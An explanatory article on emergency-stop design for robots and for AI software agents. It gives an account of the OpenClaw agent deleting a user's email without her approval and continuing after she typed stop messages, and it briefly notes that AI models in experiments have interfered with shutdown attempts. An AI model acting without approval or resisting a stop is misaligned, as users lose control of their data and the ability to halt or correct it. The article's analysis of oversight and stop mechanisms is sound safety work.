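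According to specialists in Control Design, the international standard for machine electrics requires the system to monitor such links automatically and show their status, warn the operator before the signal becomes too weak to control the machine, and stop the machine once the link has been down for a set time. The designer chooses that time based on a risk assessment. If the time is very short, every burst of interference stops the robot and staff lose patience with it. If it is half a second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s can travel another 0.75 m after losing contact before it begins to brake.

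The continuous signal from the remote shows that the link works, but not that anyone is holding the remote, so a remote left in a kitchen drawer may let the robot keep running all evening.

An enabling device solves part of this problem by requiring someone to hold it. It is a three-position switch whose contacts are open when it is released, closed when it is squeezed halfway, and open again when it is squeezed hard. The robot therefore stops whether a startled person lets go or clenches their hand, whereas a simple hold-to-run switch would keep it moving if they clenched. After a hard squeeze, the person has to let go completely before the switch will permit motion again, because otherwise relaxing the hand would return the switch to the middle position and re-enable the robot. According to ABB's manual for its IRB 6400R industrial robot, the device allows hazardous functions but does not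 initiate them, so moving the robot takes a separate command.

Enabling devices suit a technician who is teaching a robot arm its movements, or a person steering a robot at close range. They are no use for a robot that serves tables by itself, because someone would have to squeeze the switch all shift. They also do not replace an emergency stop, because the same person can re-enable the robot a moment later without a reset.

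The specialists gave different answers when the reader asked whether a touchscreen could serve as an emergency stop. Rebecca Stephenson, of the engineering firm Gray Solutions, thought it might be technically feasible, depending on how reliable, visible and easy to operate the touchscreen was. The specialists from Sick said that the standards do not permit it, because a touchscreen has no contacts that a hand can force open and stops working if it loses power or someone reprograms it. Shida would accept a screen or remote as an extra way to trigger the stop, but not as a replacement for the required device.

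The Sick answer is the most convincing for a robot's only emergency stop. A phone is worse than a fixed screen because it may be locked or showing another app. People also can't find a button on it by touch while watching a robot's arms, and wet or greasy fingers make it harder to use. An app can still be a valuable addition, since someone across the room who already has the right screen open may stop the robot sooner than a colleague who has to run to it.

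### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot moves at speed *v*, a person takes time *t*ₚ to reach and press the button after deciding to, the robot takes time *t*ᵣ to respond, and it then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*. It travels

*d* = *v*(*t*ₚ + *t*ᵣ) + *v*²/(2*a*)

The first term is the distance covered at full speed before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. For example, a robot might move at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, respond in 0.2 seconds and brake at 1 m/s². If a person needs 1.5 seconds to reach the button, the robot travels 2.55 m at full speed and another 1.13 m while braking, a total of about 3.7 m. If the person is already holding the button and needs only 0.5 seconds, the total is about 2.2 m.

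| Situation | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1.5 s away | 2.55 m | 1.13 m | 3.7 m |
| Button in hand, 0.5 s | 1.05 m | 1.13 m | 2.2 m |
| Button in hand, but the link fails and the robot waits 0.5 s longer | 1.80 m | 1.13 m | 2.9 m |
| Button 1.5 s away, brakes twice as strong | 2.55 m | 0.56 m | 3.1 m |
| Button 1.5 s away, robot at half speed | 1.28 m | 0.28 m | 1.6 m |

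Pressing the button one second sooner shortens the robot's stopping distance by 1.5 m. Brakes that stopped the robot instantly would shorten it by only 1.13 m, and they would throw off anything on its tray. Halving the robot's speed helps more than either change, because it halves the distance travelled before braking and quarters the braking distance.

If a toddler is standing 2 m in front of this robot and a person needs 1.5 seconds to reach the button, the robot hits the child at its full 1.5 m/s, because it has not started to brake. If the person is already holding the button, the robot still hits the child, but at about 0.6 m/s. Neither result is acceptable, so the robot also needs sensors that trigger a protective stop. These figures also leave out the time the person takes to notice the danger and decide to act, and the robot travels another 1.5 m for each second of that.

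Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it soon makes up most of the stopping distance for fast robots. Taylor (2026), in *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now*, describes a robot that ran 100 metres two tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. Nobody had programmed it to stop, and it ran into a cushioned wall. Braking at 1 m/s² from its average speed of about 10.7 m/s would have taken roughly 57 m.

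### Where to put the button among strangers

Factory designers put emergency stops at each operator's station, and also at entrances, exits and loading points where the risk assessment calls for them. A robot that roams through a shop has no fixed station, so the obvious place for a stop button is on its body. *Care-O-bot 4 Safety* describes a service robot with one button on the front of its torso, another on the rear, and a wireless stop. Two buttons cost little, and they let people stop the robot from behind without stepping into its path, or from the front without reaching around its arms. The robot also has laser scanners all around its base that stop it near obstacles even if nobody presses a button.

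The button's height also affects how easily people can use it. A button on top of a tall robot is out of reach for a child or someone in a wheelchair, and one at ankle height on a cleaning robot requires people to bend down beside a moving machine. Designers should test placements with people who have never seen the robot, and record how many find the button and how long they take.

The rule against labels depends on people recognising a red button on yellow. Many strangers will know it from escalators and petrol stations, but some may think only staff are allowed to press it, or that they'll have to pay for the interruption. A sign elsewhere on the robot could say that anyone may use the red button in an emergency. That would leave the button and its background clear, as ISO 13850 requires, and people could read the sign before anything went wrong. Keeping other large red and yellow shapes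 off the robot, including the company's logo, would also help.

The more obvious the button is, the more people will press it by accident, out of curiosity or to annoy the staff. ISO 13850 has a clause on preventing unintended presses, and some mobile machines have a raised collar around the button. The European Commission paper allows collars only if they leave the button accessible. It rules out full collars in principle, although a manufacturer may be able to show by testing that a particular one works. The paper also rejects hinged flaps that carry a red button and press the real stop button underneath when hit, because a flap can stay open and leave people with nothing to hit.

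Deliberate presses are harder to prevent, since a collar that keeps out a mischievous teenager also keeps out a frightened customer. It is better to let anyone stop the robot but restrict who can restart it, for instance with a key. The robot can also alert a supervisor and record the time of each press. If customers stop it ten times a day and each stop takes three minutes to sort out, the restaurant loses half an hour of staff time a day, which is annoying but much less serious than a bad injury. The main danger is that staff get fed up and tape over the button. Managers who see frequent presses should find out why before blaming the public, because the robot may be driving too close to people.

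### Two stops on the NimbRo robot

*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot from the University of Bonn with two different emergency stops. It weighed about 140 kg and had two arms on a wheeled base. A remote operator wore a virtual reality headset and controlled the arms through an exoskeleton, a pair of motorised arms attached to the operator's hands. The system won the competition in November 2022.

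The first control was wireless and acted through software. When triggered, it made the robot's arms and head hold their positions, though people could move the arms by hand after pressing a button on them. It also cut power to the base so that someone could push the whole robot out of the way. The second control was a button on the robot that cut the battery power and shut down everything, including the motors, sensors and control computer.

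The wireless stop works from a distance and makes it easier to free somebody the robot has pressed against a table, but it needs working software. The button works without software, but someone has to reach the robot to press it. The operator's station had a similar pair of stops because its motors were attached to a person. Cutting power to the station made mechanical brakes hold each joint in place.

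The arms also had their own protective stops, which an operator could trigger by hitting an object at high speed. To keep a bump from ending a competition run, the team modified the arms' firmware so that a monitoring program could restart them automatically unless someone had triggered the manual stop. This is a good way to apply the priority rule to a robot that recovers from its own faults, because only a person may clear a manual stop, while software may still clear the protective ones. Pressing the manual stop also turned the operator's view red and showed on lights under the robot, so people at both ends could tell why it had halted.

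Another recovery feature used a separate device to reboot the control computer if it froze. The software then resumed operation automatically, and the whole process took less than a minute. This made sense in a contest where the crew could not intervene without aborting the run. A company using the same feature in a public place, such as a shop, would have to make sure that the robot did not also resume by itself when someone released the hardware stop and the power came back on.

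### Satyress and the robot that people can stab

Satyress, a California startup, is designing ThreeHalves, a remote-controlled, four-legged robot, to carry chainsaws and other tools in forests and disaster zones. The robot is just under 7 feet tall and weighs about 240 pounds (109 kg), according to The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top*. It has an emergency stop button on its stomach and air reservoirs in its chest and on its back. If the air pressure is lost, pins lock every joint. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* reports that the company's graphics show a knife and a gun being used to pierce the reservoirs and stop the robot instantly.

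The instructions spread widely in July 2026, when ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) republished a Newsweek article about them, but FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* says the website had already been live for over a year. A company representative told The Debrief that any software or control system could have a problem, and that the reservoirs let people lock the brakes from a distance without necessarily wrecking the robot.

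The principle is sound. Air pressure holds the locks open, so losing pressure stops the robot, just as losing current does in an emergency stop circuit. Air brakes on heavy trucks work similarly. A punctured tank also keeps the robot stopped until somebody repairs it, and a software fault cannot release the locks in the meantime.

It is a much less attractive way for ordinary people to stop a robot. Anyone using a knife or reaching for the button on the stomach has to get within range of a chainsaw. Someone with a gun can stay further away but may miss, and ChinaTechNews points out that shooting a malfunctioning robot may not be legal. A valve that vents the air when someone pulls a long cord or when a radio signal disappears would use the same locks without requiring a weapon.

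Nobody yet knows how well this design works. ThreeHalves was not a functional robot when The Debrief spoke to the company, and FOX Weather reported that its two-person team was still developing the bottom half. The important tests will measure how quickly the pressure falls through a small hole and whether the robot stays upright when every joint locks mid-step.

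## Why can typing "stop" fail, and how is a working software stop built?

Pressing the red button on a robot opens a circuit, so no software has to interpret what the person meant. Typing "stop" to a chat agent is less direct, because people usually type it in the same window as every other message. A separate program that detects the word can end the task at once, but if the word goes to the AI model as ordinary text, the model may receive it late, or receive it in time and continue the task anyway.

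### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. It runs commands, handles email and manages calendars. Much of its appeal is that users don't have to sit at the computer. Krebs on Security (2026) quoted the security firm Snyk on engineers whose agents fix failing tests "while they're away from their desks".

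Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. On 23 February 2026 she posted on X that the agent had been deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation and described her screenshot of the chat. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. Instead, it started running commands to clear the inbox. One command was labelled in a comment as the "nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Another comment was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone.

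At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning the computer that ran it.

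Accounts differ on how much mail Yue lost. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, as saying that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* put the loss at hundreds of emails, and Dataconomy puts it at over 200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. "Entire inbox" is probably too strong, since even the nuclear option spared recent mail and the keep list. If the commands moved messages to the trash, as the comment suggests, Yue may have been able to recover some of them.

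### How the agent lost the instruction to wait

The agent acted without approval, then kept going after Yue told it to stop. These failures probably had different causes, and fixing one would not fix the other.

Yue blamed the missing approval on compaction. A language model's context window is the limited amount of text it can work from at a time, including the conversation, the instructions and everything the agent has read. When a large inbox fills the window, compaction replaces the older text with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a photo as a JPEG, which throws away detail. According to Yue, the summary lost the instruction to wait for approval.

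She had used the same workflow on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. That testing could not have revealed this fault, because the inbox was too small to fill the context window and trigger compaction.

Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that there are no public session logs and no post-mortem from the developers. Yue herself was not sure it was the whole story. Windows Central quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but might have missed one.

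When she confronted the agent, it apologised, wrote the approval rule into its memory file and said that it would not happen again. The apology does nothing to prevent a repeat. Saving the rule helps because the file's contents survive compaction, but the rule still works only if the model follows it.

Enforcing the approval in ordinary code would be safer. If her mail service offered the choice, Yue could have let the agent read and label mail but not delete it. The service would then have refused the deletions whatever the agent remembered. OpenClaw can also ask the user before running a command that is not on an allowed list, though it's not clear whether Yue had this switched on. Commenters cited by Tom's Hardware suggested a larger context window or a second OpenClaw to watch the first. A larger window would only postpone compaction. A second agent might catch some mistakes, but if it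 runs the same software on the same inbox, it could lose the same instruction.

### Why her messages did not halt the run

OpenClaw's stop works roughly as follows.

1. The user's message travels from the messaging app to a relay program on the computer that runs the agent.
2. The relay program compares the message with a list of stop phrases.
3. If the whole message matches a phrase, the program aborts the run itself.
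4. If it does not match, the program passes it to the agent as an ordinary message.

When the relay program recognises a stop message, it triggers an out-of-band stop. Separate software or hardware handles the signal, so the AI model does not have to read it or follow it. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to build the stop this way. But the protection applies only to messages that the relay program recognises.

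OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that in February the program accepted only six stop words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. It also accepted the command "/stop". It ignored capitalisation and surrounding spaces, but the message otherwise had to match exactly, so even "stop!" would have failed. The developers' tests checked that "stop please" did *not* count as a stop.

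OpenClaw's next release, 2026.2.24, added many more stop phrases. It also accepts trailing punctuation and stop words in several other languages, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

| Message | Before release 2026.2.24 | From release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| stop | Halts the run | Halts the run |
| stop! | Ordinary message | Halts the run |
| stop please | Ordinary message | Halts the run |
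| Do not do that | Ordinary message | Halts the run |
| Stop don't do anything | Ordinary message | Halts the run |
| STOP OPENCLAW | Ordinary message | Halts the run |
| What's going on? | Ordinary message | Ordinary message |

All three of Yue's orders would have failed before the release and worked after it. The new code also handles the curly apostrophe that many phones put in "don't".

Yue's messages therefore probably failed because they did not match the list, but this is an inference. The release notes do not mention her, and the developers have not published an account of what happened on her machine. PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply on X telling Yue that the agent would have aborted if she had "just said 'stop'", but does not say who wrote it. The strongest evidence is that the new list includes "stop don't do anything", an odd phrase for a programmer to think of unprompted.

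PC Gamer also wondered whether the incident was real, since a plain "stop" seemed the obvious thing to try first, but that isn't a good reason to doubt it. Someone watching her email disappear is likely to write what she would say to a person, and to add words and capitals when it has no effect. She couldn't tell from the chat that adding words made things worse.

We don't know what happened to her messages after they missed the list. The current OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* says that by default, a message sent during a run guides it "at the next model boundary", roughly when the model is about to choose its next step. The default may have been different in February. A message that waits for the next step can't stop a command that deletes the whole inbox in one loop, because the loop has to finish first. The comment about looping until everything old was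 gone suggests that Yue's agent may have been running such a command. Or the model may have received her messages and carried on.

A recognised phrase can also fail. Winstand, in *My OpenClaw agent started writing nonsense*, retells a Reddit user's complaint that "/abort", "stop" and restarting the model server all failed to halt an agent that was producing gibberish. The account is second-hand, from a blog with a commercial interest in the subject, and "/abort" was not a valid command in the February code. Still, a relay program can freeze, and then no stop phrase will work.

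### False stops and missed stops

OpenClaw halts only when the stop phrase is the whole message. If it halted on any message containing the word "stop", it would also halt when a user asked it to "find the bus stop nearest my hotel" or to stop sending the weather forecast at 7 am. But the whole-message rule misses some real stop requests. With the current list of phrases, "stop stop stop" and "stop deleting my email" would still go to the agent as ordinary messages, as would any stop phrase with a typo.

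How far to go in each direction depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose that a message has probability *q* of being a real order to stop, that a needless stop costs *C*ₙ, and that a missed stop costs *C*ₘ. Halting is the better choice when *qC*ₘ is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*ₙ, or

*q* > *C*ₙ / (*C*ₙ + *C*ₘ)

If a needless stop wastes two minutes and a missed one means three hours of restoring email, the threshold is 2/182, or about 1%, so the agent should stop for almost anything that sounds like an objection. If the agent is drafting a letter and a missed stop wastes one minute of reading, the threshold is 2/3. It would therefore make sense for the software to stop much more readily when an agent is deleting, buying or sending things than when it is writing text.

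Two minutes may be too low an estimate for some needless stops, because a half-finished task can cause further trouble. When a message is ambiguous, a good compromise is for the relay program to pause all further commands and ask the user whether to stop or continue. If the user didn't mean to stop, they lose a few seconds. The relay program has to make this decision itself, because asking the model whether the user sounded serious would bring back the original problem.

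Changing the list of stop words also creates a risk. "Wait" was on the list in February, but the current documentation omits it and adds "halt". Perhaps "wait" was removed because too many people typed it and then continued with a correction. But someone who learned the word last winter may now type it in an emergency and have it treated as conversation. A factory would not move its emergency stops without telling the staff, and software companies should be equally careful about removing a stop phrase.

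A button avoids most of these difficulties, since nobody can misspell it and it has only one meaning. OpenClaw's web control panel has a Stop button that calls the abort function directly, but the button didn't help Yue because she was using a messaging app. Where the app allows it, the agent's software could attach a stop button to every progress message, so that the user would find it in the window they were already looking at.

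Keyboard shortcuts can also fail as stop controls when they have other functions. A user's bug report about Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a text terminal, complained that neither Escape nor Ctrl+C reliably interrupted it. According to the copy of the report on Good First Issue, Escape also rewound the conversation, Ctrl+C also quit the program, and people on phones could hardly use the keys. This is one user's account, and Google may have fixed the problem since, but the objection is reasonable for any stop control that has a second function.

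### The layers of a software stop

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Some actions start other programs, and some take effect on other companies' computers. A stop can act at any of these points, and one that acts further along this chain halts more activity but also causes more disruption.

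| Layer | What it halts | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the text | The model's current reply | Advice the user has already followed, or a command the agent has already started |
| Abort the run | The loop and the actions waiting in its queue | Emails sent, files deleted and orders placed before the abort |
| End processes and schedules | Programs the agent started, and its future runs | Files left half-written, or requests another company's server has accepted |
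| Revoke credentials | The agent's access to an account | Changes in the account, or data the agent has copied elsewhere |
| Disable the agent or the fleet | Everything that one agent, or every agent, is doing | Any of the above, or the delay to work that was going well |

Stopping the text is the easiest part. *How is abort instant if it talks to provider?* explains how an agent program called pi does it. The user's computer drops its connection to the company running the model without waiting for a reply. The program also checks for an abort each time it reads another piece of the answer, and discards anything it has received but not yet processed. The text stops immediately, which can mislead the user, because the screen looks the same whether the agent has stopped working or has only stopped producing text.

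Aborting the run ends the loop, so the agent starts no further actions. OpenClaw's "/stop" also clears the session's queue of follow-up tasks and stops any sub-agents (helper agents that the run has started). Its reply gives the number of sub-agents stopped, so the user learns from the program itself that the stop worked. If no reply arrives within a few seconds, the user knows to try something stronger. Yue had to work out from the commands that kept appearing that the stop had failed.

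Programs that the agent has started may keep running after the agent is aborted, such as a background script that cleans up a folder. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, users should stop these processes by asking the agent to kill them. This is the weakest part of the design, because a user who has just lost control of the agent has to rely on it to finish the stop. It would be better if "/stop" ended the background processes too, or at least listed them with a button to end each one.

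Operating systems can already send a program a request to exit or kill it outright. The request gives the program time to save its work, but the program may ignore it. A careful stop sends the request first, waits perhaps five seconds, and then kills whatever is still running. This resembles a robot's category 1 stop with a backup timer.

An emergency stop should also suspend every schedule, because a scheduler can start a new process after someone kills the old one. OpenClaw can run timed jobs and "heartbeat" runs, in which the agent wakes up periodically to check for things to do. A user who kills every running process at 6:05 may therefore find the agent running again at 7:00. The schedules should stay suspended until the user turns the agent back on.

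A user can also cut off an agent's access by revoking its credentials. An agent usually reaches an email account with a token, a long code that the mail service issued when the user granted access. If the user revokes the token on the mail service's website, the service rejects the agent's requests, even if the agent is still running on a computer elsewhere. Yue might have been able to do this from her phone, but she would have had to find the right settings page, and running to the Mac mini may well have been quicker.

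This layer also has weaknesses. Some services accept a revoked token until it expires, so the agent may keep its access for several more minutes. The agent may also have a second way in, such as a browser that is still signed in to the account. And if several programs share one password, changing it locks them all out, so people are reluctant to change it. Giving each agent its own token avoids this lockout and makes it easier to see afterwards what the agent did.

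Tokens that expire quickly can also act like the continuous signal in a wireless emergency stop. If an agent's permission to delete lasts five minutes and the user's phone has to renew it, deletions stop within five minutes of a lost connection. Most people would not put up with this for an agent that sorts their mail overnight. It's more reasonable to use short expiry only for the few permissions that can do serious damage.

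Finally, an administrator can disable one agent completely, or all of a company's agents at once. Stopping them all is the right response when the fault is in something they share, such as a bad update or a stolen password. But if that is the only way to stop a single faulty agent, the administrator has reason to hesitate, because the working agents will stop too.

### How much an agent does before it stops

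The formula for a robot's stopping distance has a rough equivalent in software. If an agent performs *r* actions per second, the user needs *t*ₚ seconds to give the order, the software needs *t*ᵣ seconds to respond, and *b* actions are already under way in a batch that nobody can recall, then the number of actions after the user decides to stop it is

*N* = *r*(*t*ₚ + *t*ᵣ) + *b*

Suppose an agent deletes one email per second and sends its deletions to the mail service in batches of 20. If a user takes 10 seconds to type "stop" and the software takes one second to respond, the user loses another 31 emails, 11 from the delay and 20 from a batch already sent. If the message fails and the user reaches the computer a minute after starting to type, the loss is 81.

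| Situation | Emails lost after deciding to stop |
|---|---|
| Typed stop, 10 s | 31 |
| Run to the computer, 60 s | 81 |
| Stop button, 2 s | 23 |
| Typed stop, agent limited to 20 deletions a minute | 24 |
| Typed stop, same limit, one email at a time | 5 |

A faster control has limited benefit because the batch of 20 still goes through. Limiting both the agent's speed and its batch size helps much more, even if the user is slow to react. The agent would take longer to clean up an inbox, but few people need 5,000 emails deleted within an hour.

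These figures are invented and assume that the user is watching. If nobody looks at the phone for half an hour, an agent limited to 20 deletions a minute can still delete 600 emails. In that case, a cap on total deletions, after which the agent has to ask again, is more useful than any stop control.

### Carrying machine-safety rules over to AI software

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) requires that people can switch off individual functions of an AI application or the whole application. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany published it as a catalogue for assessing AI applications. The German original dates from 2021, before agents like OpenClaw, but the requirements suit them quite well.

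The most important one is that dependency on the AI application must not make a shutdown "effectively impossible". Machine safety has a similar rule that an emergency stop must work at all times and override every other function. Shutting down software can become effectively impossible in at least two ways. One is technical, such as when the agent has to carry out its own stop. The other, which Poretschkin and colleagues seem to mainly have in mind, is that people can no longer manage without the application. If a company's agent answers all of its customer email and nobody else knows how, the manager can't press even a working stop button without leaving customers unanswered.

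For this reason, they ask developers to describe what would happen if part or all of the application stopped working, and whether its users could take over its tasks at short notice. They add that users must keep this ability in the long term. People who have not done a task for two years may have forgotten how, so a company that passed this check when it introduced the agent could fail it later.

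The catalogue also calls for shutdown scenarios, much as a machine's designer uses a risk assessment to decide where to put emergency stops. For each scenario, the developer records why someone would shut the application down, how urgent it is, who would do it and how, the consequences, and how to make up for the outage. The developer then weighs the consequences of shutting down against the damage from letting the application run. An email agent would need at least one scenario for unwanted deletions, which must be stopped within seconds, and another for a stolen password, where the first step is to revoke access.

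Machine safety is mostly about injuries, but the catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues also covers violations of personal rights, such as discrimination that the developer cannot fix immediately. A hiring program that has started to reject older applicants may need a stop even though it physically injures no one. There may be no visible sign of trouble, so someone has to check the results regularly and have the authority to act on them.

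The shutdown requirements are weaker than ISO 13850 in another respect. Developers must document the shutdown options and how they have prepared for the side effects, but the requirements don't include a single action to stop the system, a stop that lasts until someone resets it, or a maximum failure rate. A developer could therefore meet them by thoroughly documenting an awkward stop. An assessor applying the machine rules properly would also have to start a harmless task, stop it, and time how long the last action takes to finish.

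Yue wanted the level of autonomy that the catalogue calls a human in the loop, where the application cannot complete a task without confirmation. Once the agent lost her instruction, she became, without warning, a human *on* the loop, who supervises and steps in when something unexpected happens. That arrangement needs a much better stop control.

### What the makers of agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the broadest picture of which agents have a stop control. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates and recorded 45 items of information about each, including emergency stops. At least one other person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but they made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

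The four agents that ran autonomously with no documented stop were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, which is too few for such a basic safety feature. The remaining six are in neither group.

Businesses can use HubSpot's product to build agents that handle tasks such as updating customer records. By default, the agents must ask for approval, but a business can also set them to start automatically when data changes and run in the background without asking. Nobody may be watching in that mode, so the business needs a way to halt the agent quickly once someone notices the damage.

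Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, offered no way for the user to get involved during a task, so the user could not easily intervene or steer the agent until it finished. This is a serious limitation for an agent that fills in forms on live websites. On some business platforms, the only stop control halted every agent at once.

Staufer and colleagues also looked at what users can see, which affects whether they know they need to stop an agent. Ten of the agents showed a detailed record of their actions, and six gave only a summary of their reasoning. Five offered a "watch mode" for following critical steps live. A user who sees "organising your inbox" for three minutes has much less information than Yue did, since her chat at least displayed the commands.

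The index relies on public documents, so a stop it lists may still fail in use. In February 2026 OpenClaw would have counted as an agent with a documented stop, and Yue still had to run to her computer. The figures date from 31 December 2025 and this market changes quickly, so any of the four companies without a documented stop may have added one since.

OpenAI's Dots are not in the index. Users can pause them, but someone choosing between a Dot and a rival such as Meta's Muse would want to know whether pausing also halts a purchase in progress, whether it suspends scheduled tasks, and whether it works when the agent is not responding to messages.

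Users can partly test a stop themselves by asking the agent to add a line to a blank document every ten seconds, stopping it from their phone after the fifth line, and seeing whether more lines appear. They can then schedule the same task for later and check whether the stop prevents it from starting. Developers can automate such tests and run thousands overnight. The tests should include a very long conversation, a frozen relay program and a user who types "STOP STOP STOP".

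## What should the system do once it has been stopped?

A stop can cause harm even when it works as intended. Cutting the power to a standing humanoid robot makes it fall over, and halting a software agent halfway through a travel booking can leave the user with a flight but no hotel. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which safe state the system should end up in, which often depends on what it was doing when someone stopped it.

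### When cutting the power is dangerous

A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe without power, but a humanoid may fall and do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Locking the humanoid's joints doesn't solve the problem. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, advises designers to assume that a humanoid in a locked pose is unstable. A robot with locked joints can't make the small, constant corrections that a standing person makes to stay balanced.

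The energy of a fall is *mgh*, where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. If the centre of mass is halfway up the body, a 35 kg AgiBot X2 falls with about 220 joules. The average humanoid in the IEEE study is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, which gives about 530 joules. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) lists Agility Robotics' warehouse humanoid Digit 5 at 1.81 m and 129 kg, which gives about 1,150 joules.

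People near a falling robot have little time to react. A rigid robot as tall as Digit 5 that starts from a 5° lean reaches the floor in about 1.3 seconds, and its head hits at about 7 m/s. An adult who is watching may be able to step aside, but a toddler probably can't.

Arms cause different problems. Under ISO guidance cited by Prather and Keller, a loss of power should not make a robot drop its load. But a gripper that keeps hold of a soup pot when the power fails will also keep hold of a hand, and brakes that stop an arm from falling will keep it pressed against anyone it has pinned to a wall. Limiting the gripping force helps, and so does a release that somebody else can reach.

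Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for instance when helping an elderly person out of bed, which the existing standard for collaborative robots does not cover. The person falls if such a robot goes limp, or is left hanging in its arms, possibly in pain, if it freezes. It would be better for the robot to hold still briefly and then lower the person to the bed under a carer's control. That requires backup power or a mechanical way to lower the arms, like the emergency lowering control on many patient hoists.

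### Freezing, sitting, going limp and switching off

| End state | Safest when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze with the motors powered | The robot is balancing or holding something, and nobody is trapped | A fault can still move the motors |
| Freeze with brakes on and power off | The robot has a stable base | A legged robot may topple, and a pinch continues |
| Sit or kneel, then cut the power | A balancing robot has clear floor beneath it and a second or two to spare | The movement may hit or trap someone |
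| Go limp | A light arm is pressing on someone and can't drop onto them | Loads fall, and a standing robot collapses |
| Cut all power at once | There is smoke or a risk of electric shock, or nobody can trust the controls | The result depends on the brakes, and the sensors go off too |

When the power is cut, a robot without brakes goes limp, whereas one with spring-applied brakes freezes, so buyers should ask which will happen.

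For a humanoid on its feet, sitting down before the power goes off is usually the best of these options. It fits a category 1 stop, but if the usual backup timer cuts the power too early, the humanoid will fall, whereas a wheeled robot would only stop more roughly. The timer's delay should be longer than the slowest descent the designers measured, including descents with a full load.

Prather and Keller sketch a scale for how a robot behaves after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

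- At level 0, it loses all power immediately.
- At level 1, brakes absorb its motion.
- At level 2, it curls up to make itself smaller, whatever is around it.
- At level 3, it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state. A sublevel adds enough reserve power to do this after the main supply fails.
- At level 4, it always works in a pose from which a collapse would not endanger anyone.

The scale is an example for future standards committees, and a higher level isn't always safer. Level 3 relies on cameras and planning software, either of which may have just failed. Level 4 has the big advantage that nothing needs to work after the failure, but a robot with diners on both sides has no safe direction to fall. In a restaurant, a light robot or a wheeled base seems more realistic.

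Moving to a safe state can also surprise people. Someone who has just pressed the stop button may lean in to help a colleague, without expecting the robot to fold its legs. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, but a humanoid may have to recoil or swing a limb to avoid falling. A robot that sits should probably go straight down, within the floor area it already occupies, and sound a warning as it moves.

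### What Agility changed on Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that, up to its third generation, the Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop for safety. Agility then added a safety controller, but put it outside the robot, and communication problems between the two made the robot fall. A wheeled robot should stop when it loses the signal, but a robot that has to balance can fall if it follows the same rule, unless it can still lower itself or find its footing without the link.

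Agility later moved the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power during this stop until the robot can stop without falling over. The company still didn't consider this enough to protect people working around Digit, so it kept every deployed robot behind barriers.

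Digit 5, which Agility introduced on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026), is supposed to work without them. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes Agility's statement that the robot watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

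This is a protective stop, since nobody presses anything. Its main advantage is that the robot is already low if something then goes wrong. If sitting lowers the centre of mass to half a metre, the energy of a fall drops from about 1,150 joules to 630. A seated robot is also less likely to topple.

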